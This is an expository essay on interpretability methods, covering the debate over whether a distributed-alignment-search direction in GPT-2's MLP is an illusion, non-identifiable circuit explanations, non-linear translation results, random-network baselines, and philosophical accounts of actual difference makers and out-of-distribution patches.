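If the patched network outputs 4, the result fits only the first hypothesis. The output for one pair of inputs might match the prediction by chance, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report interchange accuracy.

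*Causal Abstraction*, which Geiger and others published in its final form in 2025, also restricts how the map may translate values. The map must translate the value u takes on an input into the value the algorithm's variable has on the same input. Values of u that no input produces have no translation. If two inputs give u the same value but give the algorithm's variable different values, there is no consistent map and the hypothesis fails. For example, if u is 3 on both (1, 2, 5) and (0, 3, 5), u cannot be carrying a.

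This rule stops researchers from inserting an arbitrary number and reading a meaning into the result. It does not exclude the disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, in the three-unit network where h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2·h2 + h3. A patch along this direction sets its coordinate to a value that some input produces. Only the combination of that value with the other coordinates is new, and the alignment ignores the other coordinates. An algorithm that copies x into a middle variable, and then copies that variable to the output, is therefore an exact causal abstraction of the network whether we align the middle variable with this direction or with h3.

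Interchange accuracy is a weaker standard than the full definition. Erik, writing with others on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that it compares only the final outputs, so an algorithm with several intermediate variables can score 100% without being a valid abstraction. In the extreme case, the network and the algorithm both output a constant, and the algorithm scores 100% whatever mechanism it contains. But the two standards are equivalent when there is only one intermediate variable, as in the three-unit network. Critics of the disputed direction therefore cannot say that it passes only because the test is weaker than the definition.

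### The counterexample

Wu and colleagues use the null-space removal test of Makelov and colleagues to define an illusory direction. They split a direction v into v_n, which lies in the null space, and the remainder v_r. The illusion effect is the output after patching along v minus the output after patching along v_r. The direction is illusory if patching along v has the intended effect but patching along v_r has a much smaller one.

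They then apply the definition to h3, the unit that the other side presents as the faithful one. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The direction is v = (0, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The null space contains every vector with 2·h2 + h3 = 0, so (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 2) span it.
2. The direction v overlaps with the second of these vectors. Its projection onto the null space is v_n = (0, −0.4, 0.8).
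3. Subtracting this from v leaves v_r = (0, 0.4, 0.2).
4. Suppose the network runs on x = 1 and the patch comes from x' = 5, so the hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4). Patching along v raises the output from 1 to 5.
5. Along v_r, the difference between the runs is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Adding 0.8·v_r to the hidden state gives (1, 0.32, 1.16), and the output is 1.8.

The output rises by 0.8 instead of 4, so only 20% of the effect remains. By the definition, h3 is an illusion.

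The last step is mistaken because the formula for subspace patching assumes a vector of length 1, but v_r has a length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a patch of the subspace that the remainder spans, which is the same whatever the vector's length. Scaled to length 1, the remainder is (0, 2, 1)/√5. Patching along it gives a hidden state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. Rescaling therefore makes the illusion effect vanish. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales the vectors, but they incorrectly say that this would make the illusion effect even larger.

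Even with the mistake corrected, the test doesn't work, because the disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 now passes too. This network outputs a single number, so only one direction is perpendicular to the null space. Removing the null-space component from any direction that affects the output leaves this same direction, up to scale, and patching along it always gives x'. Without rescaling, both directions fail, and the supposedly faithful one keeps only 20% of its effect, compared with 40% for the other. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions in this network, which is close to what Wu and colleagues wanted to show.

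Makelov and colleagues could answer that the toy network leaves out the most important feature of the real case. In GPT-2, the name-order signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. We can imitate this by treating h1 and h2 as the MLP and h3 as the stream. The MLP's output weights are then (0, 2), and its null space is just h1. Removing the null-space part of the disputed direction leaves h2, which is zero on every input, so the second patch does nothing and the test classifies the direction as an illusion. The stream has no null space, so h3 passes. They want this result, but they get it only by deciding which units belong together before running the test.

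### What the null space does and doesn't show

The reply also argues that the activations real inputs can produce usually fill only a small part of the space, which need not be perpendicular to the null space. In the three-unit network, they all lie on the line through (1, 0, 1). This line isn't perpendicular to the null space, because h1 varies with the input even though the output ignores it. A good description of how activations vary will therefore often include null-space components. Wu and colleagues agree that misleading directions of the kind found in the MLP will be common, but regard them as ordinary facts about representations.

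Those who hold this view are right that a large null-space component is not suspicious in itself. Even h3 has 80% of its squared length in the null space. This weakens one of Makelov and colleagues' reasons for calling their direction illusory, that it relies on a large disconnected component.

The null-space removal test asks a different question, which is how much of the patch's effect depends on that component. For an MLP layer with down-projection W, let Δ be the difference between the hidden activations of the two runs. The two patches add the following to the layer's output:

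Patch along v: (Δ·v) W v_r

Patch along the rescaled remainder: (Δ·v_r / |v_r|²) W v_r

Both add a multiple of the same vector, so only the amounts can differ. If v points along Δ, the amounts are equal, however much of v lies in the null space. A direction that follows the natural difference between two runs will therefore pass, so the geometry of natural activations does not by itself make a direction fail.

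The MLP direction in GPT-2 did lose most of its effect. Most of the movement along it came from differences that do not affect the rest of the network. The counterexample does not refute this result. Whether such an effect should be called an illusion is still an open question, since the patched activation did cause the change in the output.

Wu and colleagues note that in rotated coordinates the three-unit network computes x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. They think several correct abstractions can exist at once, and that the framework was never meant to identify a single one. A researcher can narrow the choice by aligning more of the hidden variables. For example, patching h2 doesn't change the output but patching the second rotated coordinate does, so an algorithm that specifies all three units makes stricter predictions. Even so, they expect that sufficiently complex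 networks will still have several fully correct abstractions.

### Were the results artifacts?

Wu and colleagues think the result should have been judged by interchange accuracy, not by the fall in logit difference. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In earlier work on Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, some of the same researchers reached interchange accuracies of around 85%, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. Wu and colleagues therefore interpret 4% as a failure to find anything.

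They also show how the logit measure can mislead. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, although nobody would notice a change in behaviour. The arithmetic is correct, but the example starts from almost even odds. In the actual experiment, the model strongly favoured the right name before the patch, and the patch substantially reduced its confidence.

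This argument is hard to reconcile with the first one. If a score of 4% means that there is no structure to find, the direction is not a discovery about distributed representations either. Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say they consider the evidence weak but would welcome a well-supported example as evidence of latent causal structure.

They also object that Makelov and colleagues draw causal conclusions from correlations when they compare how clearly the two parts of the direction separate the two name orders. Other research has found neurons in GPT-2 XL that respond strongly to a concept but have little effect on tasks that use it. This is a good reason to distrust correlations, but it hardly counts against Makelov and colleagues' claim that the null-space part correlates with name order and has no effect of its own. The evidence that the rest of the direction produces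 the effect comes from patches.

The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so the result supports only the algorithm "return the other run's answer", and many directions could probably pass such a test. They would have trained on many facts and tested on others, much as the experiment on names did with its sentences. The fact experiments are therefore weak evidence that DAS would mislead a careful user, but they are still relevant to fact editing because editors like ROME also fit each change to a single fact. Overfitting is also compatible with the dormant pathway explanation, since it may explain why the search found a direction but not how patching that direction changes the answer, which the pathway explains.

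### A second look at GPT-2

Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order in GPT-2 Small. They trained each direction on 200 pairs of prompts from two sentence templates and tested it on a third. At the last token of the sentence, they searched seven sites in every layer. In layer 8, the main results were as follows:

| Site | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | about 11% |
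| Combined output of the attention heads | about 48% |
| Hidden neurons of the MLP | 4% |
| Output of the MLP | about 0% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | about 70% |

These figures agree closely with the earlier ones and support the view that attention, not the MLP, adds the signal. They also show that DAS can recover much of what Kevin Wang and colleagues found by other methods. A search just before this layer, across all tokens except the last, reached only 3%, so the signal was not already present elsewhere in the sentence.

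The two MLP figures are some evidence that patching the hidden neurons creates an output the layer does not normally produce. Anything the MLP contributes has to pass through its output, but the search found nothing there and a little in the hidden neurons. The gap of four percentage points is too small to prove this explanation, and the reply does not repeat the null-space removal test, which could have checked it directly.

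Wu and colleagues infer from the low scores that the MLP's activations carry hardly any information about name order. But interchange accuracy measures effects on the model's output, so it can miss information held in directions that the rest of the model doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues found that the MLP's neurons hold information about name order in such directions.

The results for single attention heads also cast doubt on interchange accuracy as the only measure. Each head in layer 8 scored 0% when patched alone, lower than the disputed MLP direction's 4%. These heads included 6 and 10, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the signal. The same two heads mattered most when the researchers left out one head at a time, yet even patched together, they scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that many heads share the work. At least as important, a head that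 contributes can still score 0%, because no single head is strong enough to change the answer.

In a further experiment, they searched for the correct name itself, using 20 directions at once. In the attention heads' output, before the layer mixes it, DAS reached 13%, while patching the whole site scored 0%. They present this as a new finding that coarser methods miss. Makelov and colleagues would see it as a warning sign, because their MLP direction also worked where patching the whole site failed, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which reading is correct.

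### Which translations to allow

Defenders of causal abstraction have since explained more explicitly how an algorithm may map onto a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under some translation. A translation re-describes the system in new variables without losing information. The standard example is rotating the axes of a layer's activations.

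They need translations because trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. In one of their examples, a network receives two pairs of objects and must output whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Earlier researchers could not find these intermediate results in any group of neurons in a trained network, but found them after a rotation.

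*Causal Abstraction* requires interventions on the translated variables to combine the same way as ordinary overwriting, so that a researcher can set one variable without changing the others. It also allows for imperfect explanations, but to score one, a researcher must specify which interventions to sample, how to measure the distance between the two results, and how to summarise those distances. Interchange accuracy is one such score, so a figure of 93% is hard to interpret without knowing which interventions the researcher sampled.

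These conditions still allow some odd cases. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares the first pair and then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, with no part that compares the second pair. But its two internal values together determine whether the second pair matches, so a translation can define a variable for that comparison, and the obvious algorithm becomes an abstraction of the circuit. Interventions then become complicated. To make the algorithm's first comparison come out as "different", a researcher has to fix one of the circuit's variables and also rewire the other so that it encodes whether the second pair differs.

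Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with no limit on translations and under mild assumptions, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. Geiger and colleagues are surprisingly untroubled by this. In Woodward's theory, we explain an outcome by showing what would happen if things were different and how to control the outcome. Even a contrived translation does this, because it specifies which changes to the network will act like changes to the algorithm. If we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they find it hard to see what more we could demand, and they are inclined to treat abstraction under translation as sufficient for implementing an algorithm.

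They set a stricter standard for explanations that have to predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, someone who follows the obvious algorithm for comparing pairs of shapes should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. To extend to new inputs in this way, an explanation should use variables that are native to the way the system operates, so that unfamiliar inputs reach them in the right form. They suggest that this requirement may justify allowing only linear translations in language models, and that other kinds of system may need other restrictions. They cite experiments in which variables found by linear methods helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task.

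None of these constraints clearly excludes the MLP direction. It is linear, a patch can set it without changing the orthogonal coordinates, and patching it had an effect even with names and sentences that were not used in the search. The word "native" might exclude it, but Geiger and colleagues don't define it precisely enough to tell. Following Harding, they do require that a system use the information in a representation. But they consider this condition met in the circuit that never compares the second pair, so they seem to count a variable as used if setting it has the right effects. Makelov and colleagues want to know whether the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes.

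Prediction could still distinguish the two kinds of direction if the disconnected information did not match the real signal on some inputs. On those inputs, patches along the MLP direction would stop working as predicted. The three-unit network has no such inputs, because h1 and h3 are always equal. They may also be rare in GPT-2, since the MLP's neurons get their information about name order from the same residual stream that carries the real signal.

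## The view that interventions leave several mechanisms standing

Wu and colleagues expect complex networks to have several fully correct abstractions and don't find this troubling, but other researchers think it is the real problem. They see the disputed direction in GPT-2 as one example of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several incompatible theories equally well. If several localized mechanisms pass every test, a researcher who reports one as *the* mechanism must have chosen it for some other reason, perhaps only because the search found it first.

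Statisticians call a model identifiable if data could in principle determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that passes the agreed tests. They count two explanations as incompatible if both simplify the same behaviour in the same way but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.

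Geiger and colleagues trace this worry to early theories in the philosophy of mind, which held that a physical system implements a program if we can match its states to the program's states so that the transitions correspond. Critics objected that this makes implementation trivial, because with enough freedom in the matching, almost anything implements almost any program. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Interventions test such relations, so they should rule out the trivial matches. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under intervention does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

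### Every circuit in a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic gates and looked for every explanation that passed the field's tests. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

A complete search was possible because the network has only 18 connections, which gives 2^18, or 262,144, ways to keep some and delete the rest. The task also has only four inputs, apart from added noise. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which alone give about 10^43 subsets, so researchers who study language models have to rely on shortcuts and usually report whatever circuit their search returns.

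The researchers searched in two orders, which correspond to two common ways of working:

- **Circuit first.** They ran each possible circuit (a subset of the network's neurons and connections) as a network of its own and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by finding a threshold that divides its activations into 0s and 1s consistently with the neurons that feed it.
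- **Algorithm first.** They started from a logical formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could carry its intermediate values. A match had to reach an interchange accuracy of 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas in this network and found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons, including at least one for each formula.

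The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Among networks with any valid explanation, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

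They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least that many. This is some evidence that the problem persists in larger networks, though the part they searched was still tiny.

### How much the explanations differ

The circuit-first totals exaggerate how much interventions leave undetermined. In Méloux and colleagues' results for another XOR network of the same size, one circuit has 24 interpretations. The first two differ only in what the last neuron computes. If p and q are the neurons that feed it, it computes "not p" under one interpretation and "q and not p" under the other.

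The two interpretations disagree only when p and q are both 0, which happens on none of the four inputs. Patching both neurons to 0 would probably show which interpretation is right, but the circuit-first tests don't include such patches. The enormous totals mostly show how little we can learn from deleting connections and reading activations.

The algorithm-first search does use patching, and it left far fewer candidates. In the same network, the researchers tried 56 formulas for XOR, and only four passed, with 12 mappings in total. Two of the four are hardly competing explanations, because they differ only in which activations count as 0 and 1. One neuron carries "not both" in the first formula and "both" in the second, while another carries "at least one" in the first and "neither" in the second.

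Patching eliminated most of the algorithms but didn't settle where the remaining ones were. The value "at least one" could be at either of two neurons in the first hidden layer, and both placements passed. The tests also patched one variable at a time and compared only final outputs, so stricter tests might have eliminated more. I think the experiment is strong evidence against relying on the usual tests, but weaker evidence that no set of interventions would be enough.

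### A translation that does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons. The problem gets much worse if a researcher may first translate the activations into new variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

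1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly weak. The researchers show that the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

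We can see roughly how the proof works with XOR. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network stores its first input, a, in a variable and later combines it with the second input, b. By the second assumption, the activations identify the input, so we can translate them into two coordinates, one holding a and the other holding a record of the whole input.

We patch the first coordinate from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0). The algorithm predicts an output of 1. The patched coordinates combine "a is 1" with "the input was (0, 0)", which never happens on a real input. To continue the run, we must translate this combination back into activations, but the network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which ones. We can therefore choose activations that make the network output 1, and the third assumption guarantees that they exist. If we do the same for every other combination, interchange accuracy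 is 100%.

The network may never use *a* as a separate variable. The translation contains the rest of the algorithm, so the network only has to distinguish its inputs and be able to produce each output.

#### Untrained models

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such translations can be learned. They trained a reversible network, which can compute complicated functions without losing information, in the same way DAS trains a direction.

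In a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, linear translations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with non-linear translations, so where the network appeared to make its comparisons depended on the type of translation. The best non-linear translation also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights, although the task has only two possible answers.

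The researchers also gave Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, sentences like the ones about Anna and Tom. They hypothesized that the model has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear translations scored 100% in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex translation scored nearly 100% throughout training.

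These experiments go beyond the theorem, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task and so breaks the fifth assumption. But one algorithm for the matching task, which stores a copy of the first object, scored around 50% with every kind of translation. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples.

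### Testing against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found places that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested a very large number of places without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since most of its methods also find explanations in networks with random weights.

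The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical inference, and to test it against the null hypothesis that a random network would have given an equally good result. The researcher runs the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can be fairly cheap.

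*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the coordinates of places clearly beat those on random versions in the final layers.

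The information can be present even when the test fails. Much of it is already in the vectors that represent the words, and it remains after they pass through random layers. Comparing trained layers with random ones shows how much the trained layers add.

The same test would reject the non-linear results on Pythia, because if every untrained copy scores 100%, the trained model cannot do better and p is 1. A researcher can also randomise a single layer. The MLP direction in GPT-2 would fail that version, given Makelov and colleagues' random-weights control.

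Beating random networks is nevertheless a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes. The test can show that a result depends on training, but two incompatible explanations of a trained network may both pass. Researchers should therefore also state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measured error. The error of an explanation e is then

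L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For interchange tests scored as right or wrong, L is simply 1 minus interchange accuracy. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, it is identifiable. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

### What could single out one mechanism

In physics, two theories can make the same predictions, so that no experiment could separate them. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. With a neural network, we already know from the weights how every neuron responds to every setting of the others. We still have to decide which simplified description should count as the mechanism, and some proposed ways of choosing achieve more than others.

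#### Asking for more interventions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If we delete either node, the network still gives the right output through the other. Three circuits therefore reproduce its behaviour: A alone, B alone, and both together. More varied interventions can restore a unique answer.

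Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The matching intervention on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

When at least one candidate is exactly right, adding interventions can shorten the list of candidates but never lengthen it. But this example has only four candidate circuits, and we knew in advance which interventions would separate them. Finding such interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem. Adding interventions also would not help when translations are unlimited, as in the theorem, because the proof already covers every interchange intervention.

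#### Preferring the simplest explanation

Minimality reduces the number of candidate circuits but does not single one out. In the example with two copies, it rules out the circuit that contains both nodes, which is the one that further interventions support. It cannot choose between A and B because they play identical roles in the network. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one because it has one more node. In their experiments, preferring sparse circuits still left more than one candidate.

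#### Limiting the translation

The theorem does not apply if only linear translations are allowed. This restriction also gave more believable results in Pythia, where the scores of linear translations rose as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction intuitively persuasive but cannot justify it formally. It assumes that networks encode information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out, and there is evidence that some information is not encoded this way. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

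Even a linear translation can give a false result. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. But a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number can make it seem that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". This resembles the MLP direction in GPT-2, except that the direction for verb number is active on ordinary sentences. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such features using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. Limiting the translation therefore removes the most extreme cases but does not guarantee a unique or correct answer.

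#### Testing on more inputs

A good explanation should keep working on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. The translation had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. Testing on new inputs is probably the most useful practical check on flexible translations, and this result supports Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on generalization.

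Testing on every input still doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, since the XOR explanations had already passed on all four input combinations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

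#### Accepting several explanations

Pragmatists reply that we don't need a unique explanation. If two explanations let us predict and control a network, we can use whichever suits our purpose. Méloux and colleagues think this resolves the dispute over DAS, because Wu and colleagues want explanations that support prediction and control, while Makelov and colleagues want to know which mechanism the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is also sympathetic to pragmatism, but holds that once we fix the purpose, it is an objective question which explanation serves it best.

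I think this reply works for some purposes but not for localization claims. We can use the direction in the layer 8 MLP to push GPT-2 towards the wrong name whether or not the model normally uses it. But to predict what would happen if we replaced that layer's activations, we need to know how much the layer normally contributes. An explanation that locates the name-order signal there would wrongly predict a large effect.

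## Does a pathway that is silent on natural inputs belong to the mechanism?

Everyone in the dispute over the MLP direction in GPT-2 accepts that patching it changes the output. They disagree about whether a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs is part of how the network works.

On Woodward's definition, a dormant direction is a cause because at least one intervention on it changes the output. I think this is correct, since the weights connect the direction to the output, so the patch reveals a real causal relationship. The mistake is to then infer that differences along the direction explain why the output differs from one input to the next. Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar inference, since many things in a cell could alter a trait but only a few explain why organisms differ in that trait.

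### Potential and actual difference makers

The philosopher of biology C. Kenneth Waters asked in *Causes that Make a Difference* (2007) what could justify singling out some factors as the causes and treating the rest as background. He calls anything that meets Woodward's definition a potential difference maker. An actual difference maker must also account for differences that exist in a particular population. In his main example, many changes to a fruit fly's cells could have altered its eye colour, but only one gene varied among the flies that geneticists studied, and it explained all of the variation in eye colour.

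Ward (2023), in *Explaining Individual Differences*, sets out his four conditions for X to be an actual difference maker for Y:

1. X causes Y.
2. Y actually varies in the population.
3. The causal relation holds for at least some of the values that other variables actually take there.
4. The actual variation in X accounts for part of the actual variation in Y.

For example, the sun's total ultraviolet output causes skin damage but fails the fourth condition because it is the same for everyone, while sunscreen use differs between people and so meets it.

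If the population is a network's runs on natural inputs, a dormant direction is a potential difference maker but not an actual one, because it hardly varies. This distinction seems to satisfy both sides, but Waters's test for the fourth condition doesn't exclude all the misleading patches. The test changes X in one or more individuals to a value that another individual already has, and checks whether Y changes. Ward calls this a swapping intervention, and it is almost exactly what a researcher does when patching in a value from another run.

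An example from Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, shows the problem. A layer computes

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

On natural inputs h1 always equals h2, so they cancel and only h3 and h4 determine y. A first input gives the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1. A second gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. Patching h2 from the second run into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the output becomes −1, as if the patch had transferred the second run's answer.

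Here h2 varies, causes y and passes the swapping test, although its natural variation never affects y. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks, but the disputed direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network has the same structure once we rotate the axes. So Waters's conditions, taken literally, exclude a purely dormant direction but not a mixture of a dormant and a disconnected one, because they require only the patched value to be natural, not its combination with the other values.

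#### Two objections from philosophers

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, objects that the choice of population partly settles what counts as the cause. If some of the flies had lacked a protein needed for eye colour, the protein would also have been an actual difference maker. This is a problem for Waters, who wanted to show that genes have a special status that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Interpretability researchers have less trouble with it because they can state which inputs they mean, but the claim that a network uses a pathway is incomplete until they do.

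Ward worries instead that a factor can help explain variation without varying itself. Her example is the 2015 photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. The colours in the photograph lie mostly between blue and yellow, as natural daylight does. Everyone saw the same photograph, so its colours are not an actual difference maker. But when researchers shifted the colours away from that range, the disagreement effectively disappeared.

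A neuron that has the same value on every natural input might still allow another component to affect the output, so its lack of variation doesn't prove that it is outside the mechanism. A researcher could check by changing the neuron's value and seeing whether other components still affect the output as before.

### Over what range does the relation hold?

Woodward's theory grades causal relations by their invariance and stability. A relation is invariant over the range of changes under which it continues to hold. Northcott's example is Hooke's law, which holds for a spring until the spring is stretched too far. A relation is stable to the extent that it also holds when background conditions change.

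Neither notion alone separates dormant pathways from active ones. If the rest of the network responds linearly to a dormant direction, the relation holds for any value we insert, so it is maximally invariant. But natural inputs produce only a tiny part of that range of values. Northcott describes an actual difference maker as a cause whose range of invariance overlaps with the values that occur in the population. To matter in normal operation, a pathway must also vary within that overlap. If a patch works at every size and for every pair of inputs, we learn how wide the range of invariance is, but not whether natural inputs ever make the pathway vary within it.

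Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, make the dependence on natural frequencies explicit. They measure how much a cause C controls an effect E by

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the hat means that an intervention sets C. They show that the quantity is well defined only once we choose a probability distribution for C. In one of their examples, a fruit fly gene can produce 38,016 different proteins, depending on how the cell cuts and joins the gene's transcript. If all versions are equally likely, the cutting and joining carries 15.2 bits of control over the protein. The DNA sequence carries 0 bits, because it is the same in all the fly's neurons. A direction that never varies on natural inputs would also score 0 bits under the natural distribution, but it could score highly if we spread the probability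 evenly over a wide range of values.

A measure that gives DNA no control over proteins will strike many biologists as too narrow. In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber therefore proposes a compromise between counting only actual variation and counting every conceivable variation. He counts changes that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that are compatible with the rest of the organism functioning normally. This includes a mutation in one letter of the DNA but excludes rewriting the genetic code after every step of protein synthesis, although that is physically possible.

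Weber's second criterion is more useful for networks than the first. Patching h2 in the cancellation example arguably meets the first criterion, because h2 takes the inserted value on a natural input. But the patch breaks a balance that the rest of the layer relies on.

### How often patches leave the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates can take an activation outside the natural distribution. In their simplest case, the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Suppose two of these activations lie at (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the disc's centre. If we patch the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0), we get (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc.

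Under the general theorem, coordinate patching always stays inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes aligned with the axes have this property. For any other convex shape, the theorem guarantees that some patches land outside, but not that most do. If we draw the two activations uniformly at random from a disc, only about 9% of patches land outside it.

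They also measured divergence in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three common methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation.
- **Sparse autoencoders** rewrite an activation as a combination of a small number of learned features. The experiment compared the reconstructed activations with the originals.
- **DAS** patches learned directions, here in a variant called Boundless DAS.

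The researchers compared natural and altered activations by earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance points in one cloud must travel to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The sparse autoencoder result is perhaps the most surprising, because the researchers were only reconstructing activations, not trying to change what they represented. They point out that a measurable divergence does not make a method's conclusions false.

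### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some departures from the natural distribution do not affect the answer to the researcher's question. For example, a change within the null space of the next weight matrix does not affect claims about that matrix's output. It can still mislead a researcher who wants to know what each weight contributes, because the separate contributions change even though their sum does not.

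A divergence can also be harmless outside the null space. Suppose a variable b affects the output only through its sign and, on natural inputs, b is 2 when another variable, a, is low and 6 when a is high. Patching b from a "low" run into a "high" run pairs a high a with a b of 2, which never happens naturally. But b is still positive, so the output doesn't change. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless if the researcher claims only to have found the directions that affect the output.

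The pernicious cases activate dormant pathways, called hidden pathways. In one example, an activation with four numbers feeds three hidden units, and a positive total across the units means class A. Mean-difference patching is supposed to turn class B into class A.

| Activation | Hidden units | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First natural example of A | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural example of A | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
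| Either natural example of B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First example of B, patched | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second example of B, patched | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the two A examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works through the third unit, which is silent on every natural example, while the second works through a unit normally used for class A. The same intervention method can therefore use a normal pathway on one input and a silent pathway on another, and the success rate alone would not show which one it used.

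To confirm this, Grant and colleagues move the patched activations to the nearest point between the natural examples of A. The effect vanishes, and they conclude that divergence caused it. I don't find this convincing, because the nearest point is the midpoint in the last row of the table, and the network doesn't classify that point as A either. The check would therefore also have removed the effect of the second patch, even though that patch used a normal unit.

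Hidden pathways can also have delayed consequences. In an extension of the example, the network has a third class, C, and receives a number from the context. After the first patch, the network still answers A when that number is below 0.75, but it answers C when the number is above 0.75. Without the patch, it would answer C only if the number exceeded 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with low numbers would think the intervention had worked exactly as intended.

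Grant and colleagues insist that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim it is meant to support. They doubt that anyone could list all the harmless divergences, because we can always change the claim so that it permits another one. A researcher might even want to move an activation along the null space to test that doing so has no effect.

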